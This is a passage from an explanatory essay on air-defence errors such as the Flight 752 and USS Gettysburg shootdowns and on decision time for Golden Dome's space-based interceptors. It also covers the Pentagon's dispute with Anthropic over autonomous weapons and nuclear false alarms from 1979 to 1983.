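Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then put its air defences on alert for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had taken off minutes earlier. All 176 people on board died. The unit operated a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

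Iran's civil aviation investigators, who depended on the armed forces for information about the launch, published their final report in March 2021. They wrote that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its direction system properly, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared in another part of the sky. For a radar with a bearing error, the displacement is:

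*false displacement = 2 × distance to the aircraft × sin(bearing error ÷ 2)*

With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft 10 km away would appear about 16 km from its true position. Anyone comparing the track with the airport's departure route would have found that the two did not match.

But this error leaves the distance, height and speed readings correct. Public flight-tracking data put the Boeing at about 140 m/s and climbing, roughly half the speed of the subsonic cruise missile in the table of threats. The operator believed it was a cruise missile. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the air defence network had warned of such missiles and that the operator had ten seconds to decide. A crew expecting cruise missiles could easily miss the discrepancy in that time.

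The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. Under the unit's procedures, an operator who could not get through was not allowed to fire. The operator fired anyway, and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

A human made this decision based partly on corrupted data and broke a rule that required someone else's consent. The rule depended on the operator's obedience, because the vehicle could launch without a signal from headquarters. A technical lock could have prevented this launch, but it would also have disabled the unit whenever an enemy jammed its radio.

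Foreign investigators did not accept the Iranian report as a full explanation. Canada's forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but blamed failures by Iran's civil and military authorities, including the decision to keep the airspace open. In 2021 an Ontario court ruled that the attack was intentional, in a case that Iran did not defend. The evidence for the misalignment and the failed message comes largely from the organisation responsible for the launch.

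### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two jets from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The F/A-18s were among a group returning from strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, according to The Washington Times (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes a pilot watching a missile rise as he descended towards the carrier. The missile destroyed his jet, and another narrowly missed the second jet. Both crew members of the destroyed jet ejected and survived.

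The crew believed the jets were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation before its release. These accounts describe decisions by the crew, not automatic fire. The Navy's codeword for a possible friendly-fire situation is "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

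The title gives the approximate length of the episode, which was longer than the Red Sea captains' 9 to 15 seconds. But how much time a crew think they have also depends on what they believe the target is. This crew mistook friendly jets for missiles, and a ship facing a subsonic cruise missile may have little more than a minute to decide. Friendly jets approaching a carrier set no such deadline, so the crew gave themselves less time than they had to discover the mistake.

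The Navy's 152-page investigation attributes the shootdown to more than a single decision. Air Force Times reports that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed, along with a rapid series of errors that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes some of the causes as systemic. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, lists the Navy's main findings as too little joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the naval units. Janes reports that the Navy released the findings together with those on three other accidents during the same deployment, and that the Navy's vice chief called for more investment in people.

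The carrier had launched the jets and was expecting them back, so the strike group had the information that could have identified them. Hawley had cited carrier deck operations as an example of a "high-reliability organisation", one that does dangerous work with few accidents because its members watch for small errors. Hawley thought Patriot units did not meet that standard. Gettysburg's failure suggests that such reliability on one ship does not automatically extend to the ships around it.

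### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. It did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or another aircraft.

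People familiar with the incident later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the F-15Es, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18. TWZ found that account plausible but could not confirm it. AVweb reported that the pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*).

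Some physical evidence fits this version. Images appear to show one F-15E spinning down without its two vertical tail fins. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six people suggested shots from behind, probably with heat-seeking missiles that had fairly small warheads. Some ground-launched missiles also home in on heat, so the damage alone cannot identify the shooter.

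If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, a person in a cockpit made the decision, and it was not an automatic engagement by a battery. The sensor data and the time the pilot had to decide are not public, and it is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The former pilot said the normal procedure is to query an aircraft and, if it doesn't answer as a friend, identify it by sight before firing. But Kuwait was under attack from aircraft, missiles and drones, and an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before.

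Iran has offered its own explanation. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, describes a television interview broadcast on 17 June in which three masked men said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb an American camp in Kuwait, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft gives the claim some support. But the men placed their raid on the second day of the war, and the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of the third, Kuwaiti time. Nobody appears to have published evidence connecting the raid to the shootdowns. Binnie also describes the single-F/A-18 account as uncorroborated.

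The investigation's result does not appear to be public. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire without identifying who shot them down. On 7 December, Abraham still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

In the same war, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary finding reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the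 jet directly.

### Where the errors began

| Aircraft | Who or what fired | Time to decide | Sensor data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew, following the software's label | About 1 minute | Real aircraft, wrong label, no IFF reply | Anti-radiation missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Software, after an order to ready launchers | Not public | False or mislabelled track | Ballistic missile |
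| Flight 655, 1988 | Crew, on the captain's authority | 3 min 40 s | Largely correct | Attacking fighter |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator, without permission | About 10 s | Bearing badly wrong | Cruise missile |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Ship's crew | Within about 5 minutes | Some equipment had failed | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Reportedly a fighter pilot | Not public | Not public | Not established |

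Software produced the first wrong classification in both Patriot cases. On Vincennes, people made the first error by misreading or misreporting data that the computer had recorded correctly. In the case of Flight 752, a crew's mistake during set-up corrupted the radar's bearings, which then misled the operator. The Gettysburg investigation describes both human errors and faulty equipment. The Patriot errors also had earlier human causes, namely the broad criteria that programmers had chosen and the training that taught crews to trust the result.

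The Defense Science Board's remedy, more operator control, best suits the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. If Patriot had required explicit consent to engage each track, an order to ready the launchers could not have led to a missile being fired. The same requirement would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew accepted the software's classification. It would have made no difference to flight 655, because the decision to fire was already the ship's captain's.

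Software could have helped the crew of the Vincennes without controlling the missiles. A program that compared successive heights could have displayed "climbing" beside the track, and one that checked the track against air corridors could have marked it as a possible airliner. Fully automatic fire might also have spared the airliner, depending on the conditions the crew had entered. The system would have held fire if those conditions required a descending target, but might have fired if they required only an approaching track labelled hostile.

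In four of the six rows, someone mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile. Besides affecting the estimate of whether the track is hostile, that mistake shortens the time the defending crew think they have and leaves the people on board out of their calculation. In the earlier formula for when to fire, the harm of hitting a friend raises the certainty required, but a crew who are sure they are looking at some kind of missile may see no such harm.

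People outside the firing crew often had information that could have exposed the error. The captain of Sides had judged flight 655 harmless, Tehran's civil controllers knew that flight 752 had taken off, and the Truman knew that its jets were returning. Hearing from them could have helped the crews more than rechecking the same console, but only if the information had arrived in time and the crews had believed it. Much also depends on what a crew does when it loses communications, as happened to the Tor unit and the battery that shot down the Tornado. A rule to hold fire when cut off would have saved the Tornado. The Tor unit already had such a rule, and flight 752 would have survived if the operator had obeyed it. If the target had been a real missile, though, either crew could have died by holding fire.

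Hawley considers mistakes like those of 2003 "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems will eventually produce through unexpected interactions. On this view, better training and displays can make shootdowns rarer but cannot eliminate them. The mix of causes in these cases is consistent with this view, although most of the cases also involved specific faults that somebody could have corrected beforehand.

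### What accident records leave out

These cases cannot show whether people or machines make mistakes more often, because investigators study shootdowns that went wrong, while a correct automatic shot usually leaves only a log entry. Suppose a force makes 1,000 automatic engagements and 100 manual ones, and two of each hit friendly aircraft. Inquiries would record two accidents of each kind, but the error rate would be 0.2 percent for automatic engagements and 2 percent for manual ones. Even comparing those rates would be unfair if crews used automatic fire mainly against ballistic missiles, which are easier to identify, and kept manual control for aircraft whose identity was in doubt.

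Prevented errors are even harder to count. The third aircraft that Gettysburg targeted is in the public record only because the ship had fired at two others. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, none of which ended in a shootdown. The Army left that war with more confidence in the system, but if it had counted those close calls systematically, it might have recognised the danger 12 years before the Tornado was shot down. Hawley also writes that errors like those of 2003 continued in later tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the test script.

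Tests can supply some of the missing figures because the organisers know the true identity of every track. The organisers could count how often the software proposes a wrong shot, how often the crew stops it, and how often the crew wrongly stops a correct one. Combat logs could add the number of friendly tracks each battery detected and the mode it was in. Without such records, a period with no mistaken shootdowns may be due to careful crews, accurate software, or merely a lack of friendly aircraft nearby.

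Failing to fire at a real threat also goes unnoticed unless it causes damage. USS Stark's failure to defend itself led to an inquiry because 37 people died. If the Iraqi missiles had missed, the ship's failure to use its gun would probably have attracted little attention.

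## Space-based interceptors and the Golden Dome dispute

No country is known to have space-based interceptors in service, so the argument about them rests on calculations, with no accidents or combat logs to study. They are also the hardest case for human approval, because an interceptor in orbit has to reach a missile before the missile's engines stop, which can happen less than three minutes after launch.

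The United States wants space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole country. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The order asked for large numbers of interceptors in orbit that could destroy missiles in the boost phase.

### Why aim at the boost phase

An intercontinental ballistic missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

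The coasting phase gives the defence the most time, but it also gives the attacker the best chance to hide the warhead among balloons, spent rocket parts and scraps of insulation. The defence can use sensors to look for differences in temperature, spin or radar echo, but the attacker can remove many of them, for example by putting the warhead inside a balloon as well.

Suppose a warhead and nine balloons look identical, and the defence can spare four interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting. The chance of destroying the warhead is 32 percent. If a sensor could rule out six of the balloons, the same four interceptors would have an 80 percent chance. Even with 20 minutes to study the ten objects, an operator could not identify the warhead without a measurement that distinguishes it from the balloons.

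During the boost phase, the warhead and its decoys are still on the missile, and the bright exhaust shows where it is. A single hit can stop them all, so the defence doesn't have to find the warhead among balloons, but it has very little time to act. In the last part of the interception, the interceptor also has to shift its aim from the exhaust to the much dimmer body of the missile, and nobody has demonstrated a way to do this. Even a hit may leave the warhead intact, and it could then fall short and explode in Canada or a different part of the United States.

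Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft usually have to launch from 500 km or more from the missile's path, because they must be kept somewhere safe. The American Physical Society calculated that even fast interceptors launched from that far away could not protect Boston from a solid-fuel missile launched from the north of North Korea. Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem by passing over the launch site.

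### The first 170 seconds

In the conference talk *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the Society's study, gives the timing for a solid-fuel missile. Its engines burn for about 170 seconds. The defence probably cannot fire in the first 45 seconds, even automatically, and it would usually need another 30 seconds or more to judge whether the rocket is an attacking missile.

| Time after launch | What happens |
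|---|---|
| 30 s | Satellites detect the rocket |
| 45 s | Earliest possible shot, with no time for a decision |
| 75 s | Earliest shot after 30 seconds of judgement |
| 150 s | A missile from Russia's nearest base is fast enough to reach Seattle |
| 170 s | The engines burn out |

The 30-second detection figure comes from the Society's earlier work, which assumed that clouds would hide the rocket until it had climbed to about 7 km. Computers then need about 15 seconds to estimate its direction well enough to aim. Liquid-fuel missiles climb more slowly, so the earliest shot comes at 65 seconds, but they also burn longer. North Korea's Hwasong-15, for example, burns for 289 seconds.

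In those 30 seconds, someone would have to judge whether the object was a long-range missile or instead a satellite launcher, a research rocket, a shorter-range missile or a trick. They might also need to check that the defence's own sensors were working properly. A satellite launcher and a long-range missile can look much alike in the first minute, and their paths differ more clearly only later in the burn, when it may be too late to fire an interceptor.

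In Lamb's example, the Seattle missile leaves only 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight once the 30 seconds have passed. An attacker could shorten this time with a faster-burning missile. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for an American foreign policy institute, Stein, Lewis and Lair cite a 1990 argument that designers could cut the burn to 100 seconds if they accepted a lighter payload. If the decision came 75 seconds into that burn, the interceptor would have 25 seconds to reach the missile.

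### Why seconds cost satellites

On a ship, decision time is whatever remains after the other steps. The designers of a space-based defence can choose the decision time, but a longer one requires more satellites. Lamb estimates that allowing 30 seconds would take 4,000 orbiting interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten launched together. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has just over 10,000 satellites.

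The American Physical Society's 2025 report compares designs with and without those 30 seconds. The Hwasong-18 is North Korea's solid-fuel missile.

| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum numbers. They assume that every interceptor works, that one is enough for each missile, and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. They also exclude Alaska and some northern cities, which would need earlier interception. Lamb's figures cover the whole continental United States, which may be why they are slightly higher.

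The distance an interceptor can cover explains most of the difference between the two columns. It averages half its top speed while it accelerates, so:

*reach = top speed × (flight time − half the acceleration time)*

The Society assumes that interceptors have a top speed of 4 km/s, which they take about 40 seconds to reach, and that their last chance to hit the Hwasong-18 comes at 165 seconds. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds has 120 seconds to fly and can reach about 400 km. One fired at 75 seconds has 90 seconds and can reach about 280 km.

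A circle with a radius of 400 km covers about a thousandth of the earth's surface, and one with a radius of 280 km covers half that. Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the earth and cannot stay above North Korea, so the defence needs enough of them for a new one to arrive as each one leaves. If each covers half the area, the defence needs about twice as many. The Society's figure rises by slightly more, a factor of 2.25, perhaps partly because this simple estimate ignores the height difference between the interceptor and the missile.

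By the same formula, a full minute of decision time would cut the reach to 160 km and raise the number of interceptors needed against a single missile from 1,600 to about 10,000. The increase is much smaller against the slow-burning Hwasong-15, because 30 seconds is a smaller part of its longer flight.

Stopping ten missiles launched together takes ten times as many interceptors in orbit as stopping one, because each missile needs its own interceptor and all ten must be in the same area at once. After about 200 seconds, other interceptors have moved into that area. A smaller constellation could handle ten missiles launched one at a time, but the attacker decides whether to launch them that way.

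The Society's cost estimates come to $20 million to $32 million per interceptor, including launch. At those prices, the 2,000 extra interceptors that allow 30 seconds against one Hwasong-18 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion, or $1 billion to $2 billion per second. The estimates use 2012 launch prices, and the Society says cheaper launches could reduce the total by a factor of ten or more. But satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so Stein and colleagues expect that the Pentagon would have to replace a fifth of them every year.

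Better sensors would also reduce the number of interceptors needed. Stein and colleagues consider a system that could fire 15 seconds after a launch, which would require a breakthrough in detection and leave no time for a decision. They infer that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed something close to this when it estimated that about 7,800 interceptor satellites would be needed for ten missiles, a figure reported by Scoles in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. The reach formula gives their inference some support, because firing at 15 seconds instead of 45 would reduce the Society's figure of 16,000 to about 9,500.

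If the Pentagon got such sensors, it could use the 30 seconds gained either to buy fewer satellites or to give a person time to decide, but not both. If a person took 30 seconds to decide, the requirement would return to 16,000.

### The case for automatic fire

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues that these timelines require battle management without human input. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Porter had both hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks in mind. Battle management includes matching interceptors to targets, which people do badly even with a few dozen of each. This is harder in orbit because the interceptors within reach change from minute to minute.

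In an interview described in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space" and the target is attacking.

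The mistake that destroyed flight 655 could not happen in space, where there are no airliners, but a boost-phase defence could hit a satellite launcher, perhaps with a crew on board. Michael's example also fits poorly with space-based interceptors. If the 90 seconds are the time until impact, a hypersonic glide vehicle would already be back in the atmosphere, long after its rocket had burned out. Other weapons would have to stop it, possibly with friendly aircraft nearby.

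Some supporters of automation would keep people as supervisors. A contractor named Wald told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, cutting the number needed from a dozen to two. In the boost phase, though, a supervisor would have little time to act before the system fired. If it fired at 45 seconds and could call off the interceptor until shortly before impact, the supervisor might have well over a minute to veto the intercept. That is much longer than a Phalanx operator gets, and unlike extra time before launch, it would not require more satellites. However, each veto would waste an interceptor and depend on a radio link to a fast-moving weapon thousands of kilometres away. An observer might also see the launch as an attack before anyone called it off.

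### The case against

One objection is that the system would sometimes fire at peaceful rockets. Suppose its satellites observe 300 space launches a year and its software misclassifies one in a thousand as an attack. The system would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every three years, whereas nobody has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States. Operators could program the software to ignore launches announced in advance, but an attacker might then disguise a missile launch by announcing it as a satellite launch.

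The earlier formula for when to fire seems to favour shooting anyway. A nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large city. If the only harm from a mistake were the loss of a spacecraft with four people on board, a four-in-a-million chance that the rocket carried a warhead would justify firing, and the system should shoot at almost anything that climbed. The result changes only if the harm from a mistake includes how the country that launched the rocket might respond. The case for automatic fire therefore depends more on that response than on the number of seconds available.

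Attackers could also exploit automatic fire. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could use up the interceptors by regularly launching cheap research rockets with the same heat signature as a missile's first stage. An attacker could also launch one group of missiles to draw interceptors out of position and send a second group through the gap. A person given thirty seconds to judge might identify some decoys, if the extra sensor data showed them flying differently from a real missile, but the delay would not help against a second wave of real missiles.

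Satellites are easy to attack because they follow predictable paths. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended orbiting interceptors would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons used to attack them. Russia and China have both tested missiles that destroy satellites, though Stein and colleagues think these missiles cost much more than the weapons in that study.

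The American Physical Society estimates that an attacker can add another missile for about $20 million, while the defender may have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. Even if cheaper launches cut the defender's costs by 90%, the ratio would still be 100 to 1. These figures are an argument against any large constellation, whether a person or a machine decides to fire. They also give the Pentagon a financial reason to leave people out of that decision, because human judgement adds to the constellation's size.

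### Golden Dome's command and control

General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, has made command and control the programme's first priority since taking over in July 2025. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* quotes him as calling it a "glue layer" on top of the armed forces' existing systems. Nine companies are helping to develop it.

In September 2026 Guetlein said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated and what would happen once an adversary learned what triggered the change.

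A surprise attack makes this arrangement especially difficult. Three days after describing the peacetime setting, Guetlein said the programme was giving priority to defence against attacks by rogue states and attempts to kill American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Such an attempt would probably come without warning, while the system still required human approval. If the Pentagon had bought only enough interceptors for automatic fire, a 30-second approval would leave gaps in the defence. The number of interceptors bought years earlier would then largely determine how much human control was possible, whatever the software allowed.

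Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules for automatic fire written and rehearsed before the first interceptor enters service. Their model is Israel's civil defence command, whose sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection without human approval. Israel has had thousands of real launches to learn from, while operators of a space-based system would have almost no real attacks. A mistaken shot would also do far more harm than a false siren, which sends people to shelters for a few minutes. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* raises a related concern about space systems in general, that software following rules written months earlier can act before any accountable person can reconstruct why.

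The army plans to list what operators do at each terminal of the Integrated Battle Command System before deciding what AI could take over, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). The list would at least show which human judgements automation was replacing.

Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software and on new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June at White Sands in New Mexico. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that command and control had passed its tests "with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)). Without published error rates or decision times, outsiders cannot tell how much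 of the work people did in those tests.

The Pentagon aims to have a first capability by the summer of 2028, built mainly from existing systems, and to finish the shield in 2035. The space-based interceptors are less developed than those systems. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed a first round of ground tests on components such as propulsion and data links. Flight tests start in 2027, and each team that passes them will receive $126 million. Larger production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judged a full constellation feasible.

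Money may also limit the programme. Guetlein puts its cost at $185 billion, while the CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. The two estimates are probably for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the programme's design. Guetlein warned in August that a dispute over the 2027 budget put the programme at risk. In November Holmes said that work was continuing with money from 2026, and Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion.

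### The dispute with Anthropic

Missile defence also became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December 2025, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States.

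People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with the company's view said Anthropic had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed such use.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* gives a different account of the question. A defence official described a January meeting about a single intercontinental missile and summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out by phone. Anthropic denied this too. No recording or transcript appears to be public, so outsiders cannot establish what Amodei said.

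Michael later confirmed part of the company's account. In the interview described by SecurityWeek, he said Anthropic had offered an exception for the hypersonic missile and then another for a swarm of drones. He rejected this because nobody could predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" instead. By then both sides agreed that Anthropic would allow missile defence, but they still disagreed about who should set the limits on other uses.

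Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that today's AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Anthropic said it would sue.

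### Would a language model help in 90 seconds?

Both versions of the hypothetical assume that a language model could help to shoot down a missile, but no public account seems to describe one controlling such a shot. Specialised software can estimate a track from numerical sensor data and compute an interception in a fraction of a second, and testers can run it on millions of recorded tracks. A language model would probably be slower and less predictable at this.

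A model that needed six seconds to answer would use only a fifteenth of Michael's 90 seconds, though a fifth of the 30 seconds in Lamb's example, so speed alone would not rule it out. The harder problem is that if the model saw only the same track as the other software, it would have no independent evidence that the track was real, and a fluent explanation might make an operator trust a false track.

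Other kinds of machine learning have a clearer use. The American Physical Society says they might help to estimate a missile's path sooner and decide whether to fire, but that nobody has yet measured the benefit. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior commanders also expect AI to play a key part in Golden Dome's command and control, though that AI need not be a language model.

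A language model could be more useful in the hours or months before an attack. It could search launch notices and intelligence reports for planned satellite launches, draft test cases for the firing rules, or look for contradictions among those rules. People would have time to check its work, and the system could store the results in a form the faster software could use. For example, if a country had announced a satellite launch for that morning, the operator could see the notice beside the track as soon as the rocket appeared.

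## False warnings, retaliation and escalation

Retaliation needs much stronger evidence than interception, even though both decisions can start from the same sensor data. A commander who fires at a false track usually loses an interceptor, and at worst destroys an aircraft with people on board. But if a leader orders a counterstrike on a false warning, the strike kills people in another country, which may answer with a real attack.

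The earlier threshold for firing, *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*), shows how much stronger the evidence for a counterstrike must be. Unlike an interceptor, a counterstrike does not stop missiles already in the air, so *L*, the loss it prevents, is mainly the advantage of retaliating now instead of later with the weapons that survive. If a mistaken counterstrike would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, the leader has to be 99.9 percent sure that the attack is real.

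A single alarm cannot make it certain that an attack is real. Suppose a warning system raises three false alarms a year and a real attack comes once a century. Only about one alarm in 300 would be real. If an independent sensor confirms every real attack and one false alarm in a thousand, its confirmation raises the chance that an attack is real to 77 percent. Confirmation from a third, equally accurate and independent sensor raises it above 99.9 percent.

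### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live computer system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

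Brown wrote that officials took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident of this. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

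The next alarms came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some zeros into 2s. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, and more 18 seconds later. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the count rising to 200 and then to 2,020. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

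According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts disbelieved the display within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false attack appeared again and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. SAC then directed that, under most conditions, its duty officer compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The command posts also kept a telephone line open to overrule false computer warnings, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

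In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles in training and set off an alarm. The possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officials ended their emergency conference after five minutes, once they knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A second sensor could not have settled the alarm because the missiles were real, and people needed more time to watch them.

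Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because many steps remained between starting engines and an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 the GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An opinion article in Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that no warning had ever reached the final stage, a conference that includes the president.

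From January 1979 to June 1980, the warning system's operators held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater count four that went up to the next level and none that reached the president. Human review worked each time, but it was needed about twice a week.

### Petrov's alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. An American intelligence review later concluded that relations between the two countries may have been "on a hair trigger" at the time, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's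 sensors.

Petrov had less independent evidence than the Americans. He told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and that other operators had seen no missiles. But Soviet ground radars could give only about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that took about 30 to arrive, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack either. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system had flaws. He put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, and was sure it was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

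The evidence doesn't establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. A retired Russian general quoted in the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) said the warning satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the system for ordering a launch. Higher headquarters would have checked the warning, and Soviet plans probably called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov's own accounts also vary. Still, he made a correct judgement under pressure, and nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted to a confirmed warning.

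| Alarm | What the system reported | What was there | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Over 200 missiles | Test data | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| March 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | Soviet training launch | Later tracking showed where it would land |
| June 1980 | 2 to 2,020 missiles | A faulty chip | No sensor data, and screens disagreed |
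| September 1983 | 5 missiles | Probably sunlit clouds | Too few missiles, and a new system |

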